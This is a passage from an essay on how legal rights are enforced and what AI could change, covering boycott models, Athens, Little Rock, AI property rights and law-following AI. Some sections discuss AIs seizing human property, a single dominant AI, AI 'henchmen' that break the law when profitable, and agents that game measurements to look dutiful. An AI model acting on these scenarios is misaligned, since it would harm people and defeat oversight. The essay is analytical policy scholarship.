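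Such an arrangement is harder to start than to keep going. In the 2011 draft, one buyer has to go first. Ann boycotts the miller for two years, announces whose rulings she is following, and hopes that Ben will join her in the second year. If she thinks he will join with probability *p*, the boycott is worthwhile for her only if *p* × *r* is above about 0.35. If *p* is 50%, the judge must agree with her on at least 70% of breaches. If *p* is below 35%, the boycott is not worthwhile even if the judge always agrees with her. A town that has lost faith in its courts may therefore be unable to revive them, even if they are as good as they were when everyone relied on them.

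Having only two bakers makes the boycott easier to sustain in the model than it would be in reality, because each baker knows that it will fail without them. In a town with 500 bakers, Ben might well keep buying flour and leave the boycott to the other 499.

### Why the rulings must be clear and public

Only some kinds of judge could sustain this boycott. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz associate most of the features such a judge needs with law or the rule of law.

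The judge's rulings have to be public, since Ben must know about them and Ann must know that he does. Her hearings should be open, because if Ann can't come and explain why six in the morning is too late, the judge will seldom see her side, and Ann will have little reason to take part. The rulings also have to be clear. If Ben misreads a muddled ruling as a win for the miller and goes on buying, Ann may conclude that he has given up on the judge, and the arrangement could collapse.

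Stability matters because Ben gives up 6 now in return for rulings in later years. If the judge changed her mind every year, he couldn't guess what those rulings would be worth to him. Finally, the rules have to be general enough to cover the needs of both bakeries, because the judge knows little about either one and can't list in advance every delivery that might go wrong.

Philosophers usually defend these features because they are fair, guide conduct or limit government. Hadfield and Weingast derive them instead from the needs of the people who do the punishing. They ask, but don't answer, whether a legal system that relied only on central punishment would have such features at all. A government whose AI could find and punish every wrongdoer would not need people like Ben to understand or support its rulings, so it would have one less reason to keep the law clear, public and stable.

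Hadfield and Weingast also consider a market with a third buyer, a peasant, where a boycott by the other two buyers is still enough to deter the seller. Those two lose nothing if the judge never rules in the peasant's favour, so the law only has to be general enough to cover the people whose help it depends on.

### Merchants and Athenians

Weingast had worked on a similar problem before. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the Law Merchant, the commercial law that private judges are said to have applied at medieval trade fairs such as those in Champagne. Merchants at a fair often dealt with strangers they would never meet again, so the victim of a fraud could not punish it himself.

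In the model, a judge keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before each deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to look up the other party. If that party cheats him, he can sue only if he paid for the check. Nobody deals honestly with a merchant who has left a judgment unpaid. A merchant who makes 5 at each fair, and who discounts the future as the bakers do, has 45 to lose in future trade. He would therefore pay a judgment of 20 even though nobody could force him to.

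Everyone in that model agrees on what cheating is, an assumption Hadfield and Weingast later dropped. The real fairs probably did not work this way. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue that the counts of Champagne provided public courts and officials who enforced contracts. If they are right, the fairs are better evidence for a competent central enforcer than for distributed enforcement.

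Classical Athens is a stronger case, and Hadfield and Weingast later studied it with Federica Carugati. In the fourth century BC the city had officials who ran the jail and carried out executions, but no force to collect private debts. Any citizen could prosecute many public offences, and juries of several hundred citizens decided the cases. A man who won a private suit had to seize the loser's property himself. If the loser drove him off, he could sue again, and a defendant who lost this second suit owed the city as much as he owed the winner. Debtors to the city lost their rights as citizens until they paid. They could not speak in the assembly or enter the temples, and any citizen who caught one doing so could report him. This exclusion was the last resort, and it worked only if other citizens kept the debtor out.

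A rich man could avoid paying a judgment for a long time. The orator Demosthenes won a slander suit by default against his enemy Meidias, who did not pay. In his speech *Against Meidias*, Demosthenes complains that his second suit has still not been heard. The city's enforcers were also limited to adult male citizens. Women and slaves could not normally bring suits themselves, much as one would expect from the case of the peasant.

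### Why nobody takes Alaska

Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi allows that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't do this is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. He sees secure property as a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to, which does not depend on the balance of hard power.

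Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers, wants to use this to protect humans from AIs. He argues that if AIs could earn wages and own things, they would have a stake in secure property and would hesitate to rob humans, even after human labour had become worthless. An AI whose only goal was to have paperclips could work, invest its pay and buy them. Assadi also argues that AIs would not need a human instinct for property. As evidence that property does not depend on such an instinct, he notes that hunter-gatherers often force a successful hunter to give his catch away.

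Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism in Russia, where from 1918 to 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the collapse came from expropriation. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas Assadi needs a case in which robbing people who produced nothing was still ruinous.

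Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from a situation in which humans and AIs have conflicting goals and each does best by disabling the other first. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would change little. They would instead give AIs the rights that companies already have under private law to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Both sides could then profit from a long series of small trades, and either would lose those profits by attacking. Assadi points out that this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, and he wants an argument that holds even if they don't.

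Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that once AIs outcompete people at all work, people's shares and their claims on tax revenue will be worth something only if the present system of law survives. AIs therefore need a reason to stay within it. He compares them to Americans on six-figure salaries, who by his estimate give about 20% of their income to old people. They pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, not because they have any great love for retirees, though they might leave if the rate were 99%. He adds that humans start with an advantage because they own the computing power, the capital and the factories, and AIs that leased these would grow faster than any that operated on their own.

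The comparison with retirees leaves out that retirees vote and that workers expect to retire. A reader who replied to Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. Patel's point about leasing is more convincing, but only while AIs still need what humans own.

### The city that belongs to mice

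*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laws under which humans own most of the Earth would be unstable among far more capable AIs. It compares them to the founding laws of a city that give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Nobody could predict the date of the revolution or the form of the next government, but one can be fairly sure that a later visitor would find humans in charge and the mice with little or nothing.

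Assadi expects an AI to hold back because other AIs would see it as a thief. If Anyone Builds It replies that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could scrupulously respect one another's property without ever counting humans as owners. They might also have better ways to decide whether to trust an AI than watching how it treats humans. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that each could verify the other's honesty, or jointly build a third AI to act for them both. Humans could not tell an honest design for such an AI from a dishonest one, so they could not safely join in.

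The example of the mice shows less than it seems to, because the mice never understood the law and had no part in making it. Assadi follows the researcher Katja Grace in arguing that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. If they could, people might hire ants to clean pipes. He also notes that Amazon leaves a man selling ice cream on the beach alone, although the man may understand nothing of Amazon's corporate structure. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because police and courts protect the ice-cream man, and the people who run those institutions need the same protection.

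Still, law sometimes protects people who can neither trade nor fight. Courts carry out the wills of the dead, for example, and living people support this partly because they will die too and want the same treatment. Assadi's argument has the same form, but it doesn't cover the mice, because no human resident of that city expects to become a mouse.

### When one side no longer needs the other's trade

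Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes that the seller needs the buyers' custom, and that a boycott deters him only if every potential victim joins. If AIs, or the people who own them, came to need nothing that other humans sell, they would not depend on those humans as the seller depends on his buyers, and even a complete and permanent boycott would do them no harm.

If the peasant trades in the miller's market and he can replace her custom at no loss, cheating her saves him 5.5 and her boycott costs him nothing. Ann and Ben could still protect her, because their joint boycott would cost him 8.1. If the judge's rules cover the peasant, and everyone would assume that anyone who fails to defend her has given up on the judge altogether, Ann and Ben will defend her and the miller will leave her alone. If the rules cover only Ann and Ben, they can ignore her and the law will still hold between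 them. Both arrangements are stable, so we can't tell from the model alone which of them AIs would reach.

AIs would have a motive that Ann and Ben lack. The bakers gain nothing when the miller cheats the peasant, but AIs could divide among themselves whatever they took from humans. The ruler in Weingast's earlier game similarly pays off one group with part of what he takes from the other.

Assadi names three narrower rules that would defeat his argument: property rights only for a single superintelligence, for the AIs that are best at coordinating, or for AIs in general. He answers the last two by arguing that AIs will differ widely and will join the economy gradually, in organisations that mix them with people, so the line between AIs and humans may not be the obvious one to draw. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to strike a deal if they keep secrets from each other or can't commit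 to their promises.

He also thinks that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The clearest exception he finds is Tasmania, where British colonists met people who had far simpler technology, had no authorities to negotiate with and had no place in the colonists' property system. From this he infers that the risk is greater if a very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly than if AIs develop under existing law.

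Filan suggests excluding those who produce nothing, a line that every AI could see and most could accept. Assadi answers that working AIs will eventually become obsolete and live off their savings, as humans would, so they would not want a rule that lets the productive rob the retired. Filan objects that the best AIs might never become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay if they saw humans lose everything. Filan points out that the strongest could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Both arguments are speculative because no such economy has existed.

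Some anecdotal evidence bears on whether the strong hold back for fear that they will be next. People who expect superhuman AI have a reason to spare animals, in the hope of setting an example. Filan believes that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most are not vegetarian. Assadi replies that AIs will be far more aware that stronger AIs are coming, and that animals don't spare one another either.

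Filan's other worry is that one theft could set off more. Perhaps each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to rob humans, and once one has succeeded, the rest have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. The same independence that made it more likely that one of the hundred officers would refuse an unlawful order makes it more likely here that one of the AIs will try to rob humans. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another, so that a theft would remain an ordinary crime.

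There is also a practical difficulty, since few companies would pay to build AIs that kept their own wages. Assadi suggests that developers could train AIs to hand over most of what they earn, or that the law could give developers a share. He thinks this would reward companies for making AIs that are well disposed towards them. Filan points out that a company that could reliably train AIs this way could also train them to leave humans alone, and would hardly need property rights to keep people safe. Assadi agrees, provided the training is certain to work forever, but he expects the values of later generations of AIs to drift and wants the law in place before they do.

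His argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead that it needs nobody. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, the usual route to such an AI, at 5–10%. His rough guess for the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement was similar if AIs have property rights, and he thought it might be twice as high if they don't. *If Anyone Builds It* treats a single dominant AI as a serious possibility, and counts any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI. By that definition, millions of copies of one developer's model could do most of the work in the world without being separate parties for the law to coordinate.

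This problem can arise even if AIs own nothing. Suppose they remain obedient tools and a dozen people control all the best ones. Those people would still need to trust one another, so they would probably keep some law among themselves, perhaps with excellent judges. Everyone else's rights would depend on whether the dozen saw the rules protecting outsiders as part of that law, and on whether outsiders still had anything the dozen needed.

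## The view that rights need a strong central enforcer

The miller could do without the peasant's business, so the two bakers could exclude the peasant from their law and still maintain it. People who hold the third view think every society has many people in the peasant's position. The neighbours and officials who would have to act for them may be the ones who want to deny them their rights. In that case, they argue, only an authority with its own force can enforce those rights.

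### The sword behind the promise

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after almost a decade of civil war in Britain. He begins with people who have no government. They are roughly equal, since even a weak man can kill a strong one by a trick or with a few friends. They want the same things, and each has reason to strike first because he can't be sure the others won't. Hobbes calls this "a war of every man against every man". His remedy is a sovereign with enough "coercive power" to keep everyone in awe (both phrases are quoted in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, Li, Roland and Xie, 2022).

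Promises fail in this condition too. If Ann pays for her flour in advance, she has no assurance that the miller will deliver it, so she would be foolish to pay. Hobbes concluded that such promises bind only once some power can make both sides keep them. A boycott like the bakers' can make the miller keep his promises without a central power, but it protects only people whose business he needs.

In 1832, the English legal philosopher John Austin used a similar idea to define laws as the general commands of a sovereign, meaning a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody else. A command is a wish backed by a threat of harm, which, as Kolt explains, requires both the ability and the willingness to punish. A legal right is then a duty on somebody else that the sovereign stands ready to enforce. Austin thought even a small chance of a small penalty was enough,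 so a law that officials seldom enforce is still a law. But if they would never enforce it for the owner of the truck, she has no legal right in Austin's sense, even if a statute says she does.

### Dispersed force and central force

*Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Zanarone and Aldashev, 2012) examines when a central enforcer does better than many strong individuals who punish one another. The society it models consists of small ventures, each with a strong member, such as a landlord among his tenants. A landlord can keep the tenant's share of the harvest or rob the landlord next door. If force is dispersed, the other landlords have to punish him, and a ruler rewards them for it.

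Punishing is a burden, so the landlords will do it only if they trust the ruler to pay them. The penalty also has to outweigh the temptations to cheat a tenant and to rob a neighbour. If the ruler takes over all the landlords' soldiers, they can no longer rob each other, and a milder penalty is enough. Because a milder penalty is easier to inflict, the threat is more believable. But the ruler can now rob everyone. Central enforcement therefore does better when force is hard to use, for example because people can resist it or have moral scruples about it.

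In a later paper with the same title, Aldashev and Zanarone (2014) compare the state with a system that uses no force against cheats. An employer promises to pay a worker, and a ruler can seize part of what they earn. If anyone cheats and the others find out, they all stop cooperating for good. This arrangement, which economists call private ordering, works only if

(1 + *s*) × *C* ≤ *F*,

where *C* is what the work costs the worker, *s* is the share of income the ruler can seize, and *F* is the present value of all future gains from cooperating. The employer is tempted to keep the wage, and the ruler is tempted to seize part of it.

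In a state, the ruler punishes an employer who doesn't pay. Suppose he doesn't tax wages, that a court learns of a non-payment with probability *q*, and that each unit of harm costs him *k* to inflict. The state then works if

*s* × *C* ≤ *F* and *k* × *C*/*q* ≤ *F*.

The first condition stops the ruler from robbing people, and the second makes it worth his while to punish. With invented figures, where *C* is 10 and *q* is 50%, the results are:

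| Future gains | Share the ruler can seize | Cost per unit of harm | Private ordering | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 0.7 | Works: temptations total 11 | Fails: punishing costs 14 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.2 | Fails: temptations total 15 | Works: seizing gains 5, punishing costs 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.2 | Fails: temptations total 19 | Fails: seizing gains 9 |

The two papers seem to disagree about what happens when using force takes fewer resources, which favours the state in the second paper but counts against a central enforcer in the first. The results differ because the papers compare a ruler with different alternatives. In the second, the alternative is people who can only refuse to cooperate, so easier force gives the ruler an advantage over them. In the first, the alternative is many armed landlords, who can then also punish more easily, while a ruler with all the soldiers becomes more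 dangerous.

AI could help courts learn of violations and punish them more easily, but it could also help a ruler find and seize what people own. In the 2014 model, better courts make people work harder only if the ruler's power to seize is limited, since otherwise workers expect to lose their wages anyway. Aldashev and Zanarone found a similar pattern among former European colonies, where better contract enforcement went with higher incomes and more foreign investment only if the executive was sufficiently constrained. The published version, Aldashev and Zanarone (2017), also reports that faster courts harm development where political power is relatively unconstrained. These comparisons can't isolate the courts' effect, because colonisers left behind much more than court procedures, but they give supporters of central enforcement a reason to care about limits on the enforcer's power.

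### Why courts displace the neighbours

A central court can also protect people from strangers. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models traders as spread around a circle, where the distance between two of them represents how much they differ in knowledge, kinship or location. Traders who are close meet more often and hear more about each other's conduct, so gossip and refusals to deal work best for fairly small deals, often between people who are close. Courts work best for large deals, and their accuracy does not depend on how far apart the parties are.

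Many small claims never reach court because people sue only when they expect to recover at least what the lawsuit costs. If a lawsuit costs $3,000 and valid claims succeed 60% of the time, a claimant will sue only for $5,000 or more (3,000/0.6). The critic of forfeiture thought owners would give up cars worth less than that same amount. If AI cut the cost of suing to $300, she would sue for anything above $500.

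Community punishment can make up for some of the weakness of inaccurate courts. But good courts weaken the community's sanctions. Suppose a merchant has cheated someone and everybody knows it. Without courts, other merchants would refuse to deal with him. If a court would force him to keep his next bargain, they may as well trade with him, so he loses less by cheating.

Masten and Prüfer use this to explain why state courts replaced the Law Merchant. English royal courts in the twelfth century had the power to enforce private agreements but chose not to. The largest merchant ships grew from under 75 tons in the early Middle Ages to at least 500 in northern Europe by 1600. Cheaper transport changed what merchants traded over long distances, and courts could police more of their deals. Courts could therefore have replaced the Law Merchant without any increase in the state's power. Masten and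 Prüfer admit that they found little documentary evidence that merchants enforced judgments by shunning people.

If AI made lawsuits cheap for everyone, people might similarly stop shunning cheats. People would then have little other protection if a later government turned the courts against them, because starting a boycott is harder than keeping one going.

### Little Rock

The courts in these models treat everyone alike, but Black citizens in much of the American South had no such courts. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments promised them equal protection of the laws and forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. For most of the next century, local registrars, sheriffs and jurors decided whether to honor those promises.

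In 1955 two white men stood trial in Tallahatchie County, Mississippi, for murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. An all-white jury acquitted them after deliberating for about an hour. A few months later, a magazine published their account of how they had killed him, but because they had been acquitted, the state could not try them for the murder again. The jurors had the independence that makes a jury valuable, and they used it to deny a Black family the law's protection.

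Registrars were less open about denying Black residents the right to vote. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court described Dallas County, Alabama, where about 15,000 Black residents were old enough to vote and the number registered rose from 156 to 383 during four years of federal litigation. A single voting suit could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records.

Little Rock, Arkansas, at first looked more promising. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the city's school board drew up a plan to admit a few Black students to Central High School in September 1957, and a federal judge approved it. On 2 September Governor Orval Faubus stationed the Arkansas National Guard at the school, saying he wanted to prevent violence. Two days later the guardsmen turned away nine Black students. Elizabeth Eckford, who was fifteen and had come alone,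 had to walk through a hostile crowd to a bus stop.

On 20 September a federal judge, Ronald Davies, ordered Faubus to stop using the Guard to keep the students out, and Faubus withdrew it. On the 23rd, city police got the nine students in through a side door, but about a thousand people gathered outside, and the police took the students home before the school day ended. Although the students had won in court and Faubus had obeyed the letter of the latest order, they still could not attend school.

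President Dwight Eisenhower had said in July that he couldn't imagine sending troops to enforce a federal court's orders. On 24 September he sent about 1,000 soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and took command of the whole Arkansas National Guard, so that Faubus could no longer use it. Paratroopers escorted the nine into school the next morning, and the Guard, which had kept the students out, later had to protect them. The refusal check could have worked against the students, because an Arkansas guardsman might well have declined to help them. Eisenhower avoided that risk at first by bringing soldiers from Fort Campbell, Kentucky.

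The troops got the students into the school but could not stop their classmates from harassing them all year. In September 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let the school board postpone integration and held that its rulings bound state officials. Faubus responded by closing the city's high schools for a year, and a large majority of voters in a local referendum backed him.

The federal government did more for voting rights once it stopped relying on local registrars. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed federal examiners to register voters themselves. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in roughly two years. Local campaigners, some of whom risked their lives, deserve part of the credit.

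This is strong evidence that dispersed enforcement can deny rights for generations and that a central government can break the pattern, but weaker evidence that central power is enough. The federal government had enough soldiers during the decades when it left Black Southerners at the mercy of local officials, so for most of that time it lacked the willingness that Austin's account also requires. Black families and lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, not the federal government, started the Little Rock case by suing the school board in 1956, and nine teenagers agreed to walk past the crowd.

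### Who should command the machines

Someone who takes this lesson from Little Rock will see capable AI as an opportunity. A system that could read every registration file in Alabama might find in an afternoon the registrars who rejected Black applicants for mistakes they forgave in white applicants. It could also find employers who underpay their staff, or agencies that have missed a judge's deadline. Kolt points out that officials now detect only some violations because their attention and resources are limited. People who can't afford to investigate for themselves often lose the most as a result.

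On this view, elected governments should command such systems, and the companies that sell them should not decide which lawful uses to allow. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, applies this argument to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that decisions about war belong to constitutionally accountable officials rather than chief executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a private veto over lawful operations.

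The argument is persuasive outside the military too. If a developer could switch off a civil-rights agency's investigations because it disliked a case, it would have a power that nobody had voted to give it. But accountability to voters did not protect the Little Rock students. Faubus was an elected governor, and he won another term in 1958, the year after he blocked the school. Eisenhower's use of soldiers differed from Faubus's because it enforced a federal court order. Thayer's position therefore depends largely on the word "lawful", and someone other than the official who wants to use the system has to decide what it covers.

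### Perfect enforcement

The main objection to this view is that a government could enforce the law too thoroughly. Kolt discusses "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents discover and penalise even the smallest infractions. He worries that it would end civil disobedience, for example by policing online conversation, and prevent people from reforming the law.

Detection alone would not have stopped the sit-ins of 1960, in which Black students sat at lunch counters reserved for white customers and waited for the police to arrest them. The students wanted to be seen. Detection is a greater danger to the preparation for a protest or lawsuit, when activists have to meet, raise money and find people willing to be plaintiffs. In the 1950s Alabama tried to make the NAACP hand over its membership lists, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the organisation could keep them secret. A state whose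 AI could work out the membership from messages and payments would not need the lists. It could then fine each member for unrelated minor offences until few could afford to continue.

Perfect enforcement would also remove the leeway that lets people show a law is pointless. Many American states banned gay sex for decades but rarely prosecuted it in private homes. Couples could build lives together, and their neighbours could see that they did no harm, long before the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 2003. If the police had caught every couple immediately, far fewer people would have been free to show that the bans were pointless.

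Supporters of strict enforcement can reply with Ulysses Grant's argument, from his first inaugural address in 1869, that the surest way to get a bad law repealed is to enforce it strictly. That may be true if the law affects most voters and officials enforce it against everyone.

Suppose a town has 10,000 drivers who each speed 100 times a year. The police catch one offence in 100, so the average driver pays one $100 fine a year. If cameras and AI caught every offence and the town collected every fine, each driver would owe $10,000, and voters would probably have the speed limit repealed at the next election. But if the system recorded every offence and the mayor's office pursued only the 200 people who had signed a petition against the mayor, those 200 would owe $10,000 each and everyone else would pay nothing. Every ticket would be accurate, so a judge who looked at one case at a time would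 find nothing wrong.

Even-handed enforcement of a bad law gives voters in general a reason to change it, but selective enforcement leaves only the targets with that reason. Police have always been able to single people out, but they had to follow them and wait for a mistake. Perfect detection would put everyone's mistakes on file in advance, which would give great power to whoever controls the system. Kolt mentions authoritarian governments that want to stifle dissent and AI companies that could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. He adds that if people lost control of the agents, the agents might make those choices themselves.

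### Limits that supporters can accept

Even Hobbes allowed a man to resist a sovereign who came to kill him, and thought people owed obedience only as long as the sovereign could protect them. Today's defenders of central enforcement need not accept Austin's view that no law could bind a sovereign. Thayer agrees with the judge who ruled against the Pentagon that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Aldashev and Zanarone's results support a strong enforcer only where something limits its power to seize.

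Li and colleagues give a reason to insist on such limits even if peace is all one wants. In their model, a king can persecute members of his council and take their property unless enough of them vote against it. If a single member's vote can't block him, and members care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which all of them fight for the throne in every period. They fight because a member who stays out may be the next victim, and the winner can take someone's property. Strong authority then causes the war that Hobbes expected it to prevent. Judges who review the king's persecutions can keep the peace, but only if they will not later join the council and would themselves suffer if he persecuted one of its members. Otherwise he can buy them off. An AI system that could find an offence in anyone's past would make office more valuable to win and more dangerous to lose.

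Courts can also check for selective enforcement, if they can see whom officials let go. In the 1880s, San Francisco required a permit for laundries in wooden buildings. It refused about 200 Chinese applicants and granted permits to all but one of about 80 others. The Supreme Court relied on that pattern to rule against the city in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). Defendants today seldom get the records to show such a pattern, because a 1996 ruling requires some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before a court will order the prosecutors to open their files. An AI system's log of every offence it found, including those nobody pursued, would contain that evidence. A supporter of strong enforcement could accept letting defendants' lawyers search the log, because the government would keep all its power to enforce the law evenly.

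These limits still depend on the central government obeying its own courts. In Little Rock, the president eventually sided with the judge against a governor. In Minnesota, ICE violated court orders addressed to the federal government itself, and no larger government could send troops to enforce them.

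## The view that AI systems can be made to refuse unlawful orders

If nobody outside the federal government can make it obey its own courts, the people or systems that carry out its orders have to refuse the unlawful ones. Human staff do that now, though imperfectly. Supporters of this view want AI systems to do it too, so that replacing officials with AI would not remove this check on the government.

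### Law-followers and henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal most fully. It concerns future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent would be loyal to its user, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, the vehicle pound's software would refuse a police chief's order to keep a truck in defiance of a judge. It would clear a backlog of unclaimed vehicles if he told it to, but it would not forge proof that it had notified the owners.

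O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with what they call AI henchmen, which are just as loyal but treat the law only as a source of risk to their users. A henchman breaks the law whenever the likely benefit to its user outweighs the likely penalty. It may look law-abiding most of the time, as a drug smuggler does when keeping to the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer henchmen, since every legal limit stops an agent from doing something its user might want. They therefore doubt that the market alone will supply law-following agents.

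Proponents of this view worry most about AI henchmen in government. Suppose a prisoner will go blind unless he takes medicine every day for a month, and the warden, angry at an insolent remark, forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner can't sue it, because the federal statute he would rely on covers only "persons". The medical staff aren't liable, because the forged note deceived them. Some states are also immune from such suits, and there he would have nobody to sue.

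More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. Few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials, who fear prison, disgrace and questioning by Congress.

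O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically evaluates the proposal, calls this its central innovation, and looks to Spanish law for an existing parallel.

### Hart's internal point of view

The henchman resembles Holmes's "bad man", who looks at the law only to find out what will happen if he breaks it. People with the opposite attitude, which Hart called the "internal point of view", accept the law's rules as their own standards. Kolt sees two advantages in building AI agents with this attitude. They would obey the law even when nobody could punish them, which would matter if they became too capable for people to switch off. They might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who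 imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. The system might exploit loopholes that no human would notice.

Kolt doubts that engineers can do this yet. AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without doing what its designers wanted, so an agent might learn merely to look dutiful. O'Keefe and colleagues ask only for an agent that reliably behaves like someone who feels bound by the law, whatever happens inside it.

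Kolt places this work in a wider field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which he and his co-authors published in January 2026, defines the field as designing AI systems "to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". That includes carrying out legal duties as well as refusing to break the law. Software that only refused to sell the truck unlawfully would leave it in the pound, when its owner needs it released.

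### Which laws, and whose reading of them

Even the proposal's supporters don't want an agent that obeys every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and much less about jaywalking.

Who should decide what those laws require is a harder question. An agent that relied on its own judgment might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's courts have not settled. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or talking the president into a pardon.

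Two cases from American history show the value and limits of predicting how courts will rule. In September 1957, a system that controlled the doors of Central High School in Little Rock could have predicted that federal judges would side with the nine students, and it would have refused to keep them out. In 1942, a system that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's decision in *Korematsu* would have helped to force Japanese Americans from their homes. Most human officials helped too, but any of them could have refused on grounds of conscience, which a system limited only by law could not do.

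O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law need not be the only limit on an AI agent, but they prefer it to moral values as the main one because elected legislatures make it, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also treat lawfulness as a minimum, so a model may refuse a lawful request. When a law requires a model to deceive by omission, they want the model to comply as narrowly as it can and disclose that it is doing so. If a law would require it to state a falsehood, they prefer that it decline to discuss the subject, where the law allows silence.

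Many orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, and an agent that refused every doubtful one would halt much of government. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to do things that may turn out to be illegal, and that it could consult lawyers in hard cases, but they don't say how much risk is too much. A sensible limit would depend on whether anyone could undo the mistake. If it's unclear whether a court order covers a particular truck, the software can reasonably keep the truck for another day while a lawyer checks. It should not let the towing company auction the truck, because it may be impossible to undo the sale, as Bressette discovered.

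O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave the matter to human soldiers. This would work only while the military still had enough human soldiers.

The president can adopt a reading of the law that binds the whole executive branch, a power he usually delegates to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to sometimes reject his reading. If the agents had to accept it, he could prevent many of their refusals by having his lawyers write a new opinion.

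If the agents followed the courts instead, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every AI system in the government with one ruling. Presidents and companies would have a strong reason to pressure that judge, and even an honest mistake would take effect everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of any one judge's odd views, but the panel would still decide for every system at once.

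### What developers have written

Some developers already publish rules about law and power. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to help train its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, the company shares Davidson and colleagues' concern that AI could replace the people a would-be dictator relies on. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

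Anthropic's short list of things Claude must never do includes helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control, but it doesn't include breaking the law, as Kolt points out. Anthropic's rules therefore go further than law-following AI in one respect, because Claude may refuse to help with a power grab that the law allows. They are looser in another, because Claude uses its own judgment, rather than an absolute rule, to decide whether to help a police department ignore a court order about one truck.

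OpenAI relies more on the law. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable law, and neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can switch that rule off. OpenAI also rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

One objection is that private companies wrote these rules and can change them. Kolt reports that Anthropic credits five employees and several Claude models with writing its constitution. No voter or legislature approved it. A public official might reasonably ask why five people at a company should decide which government projects are legitimate.

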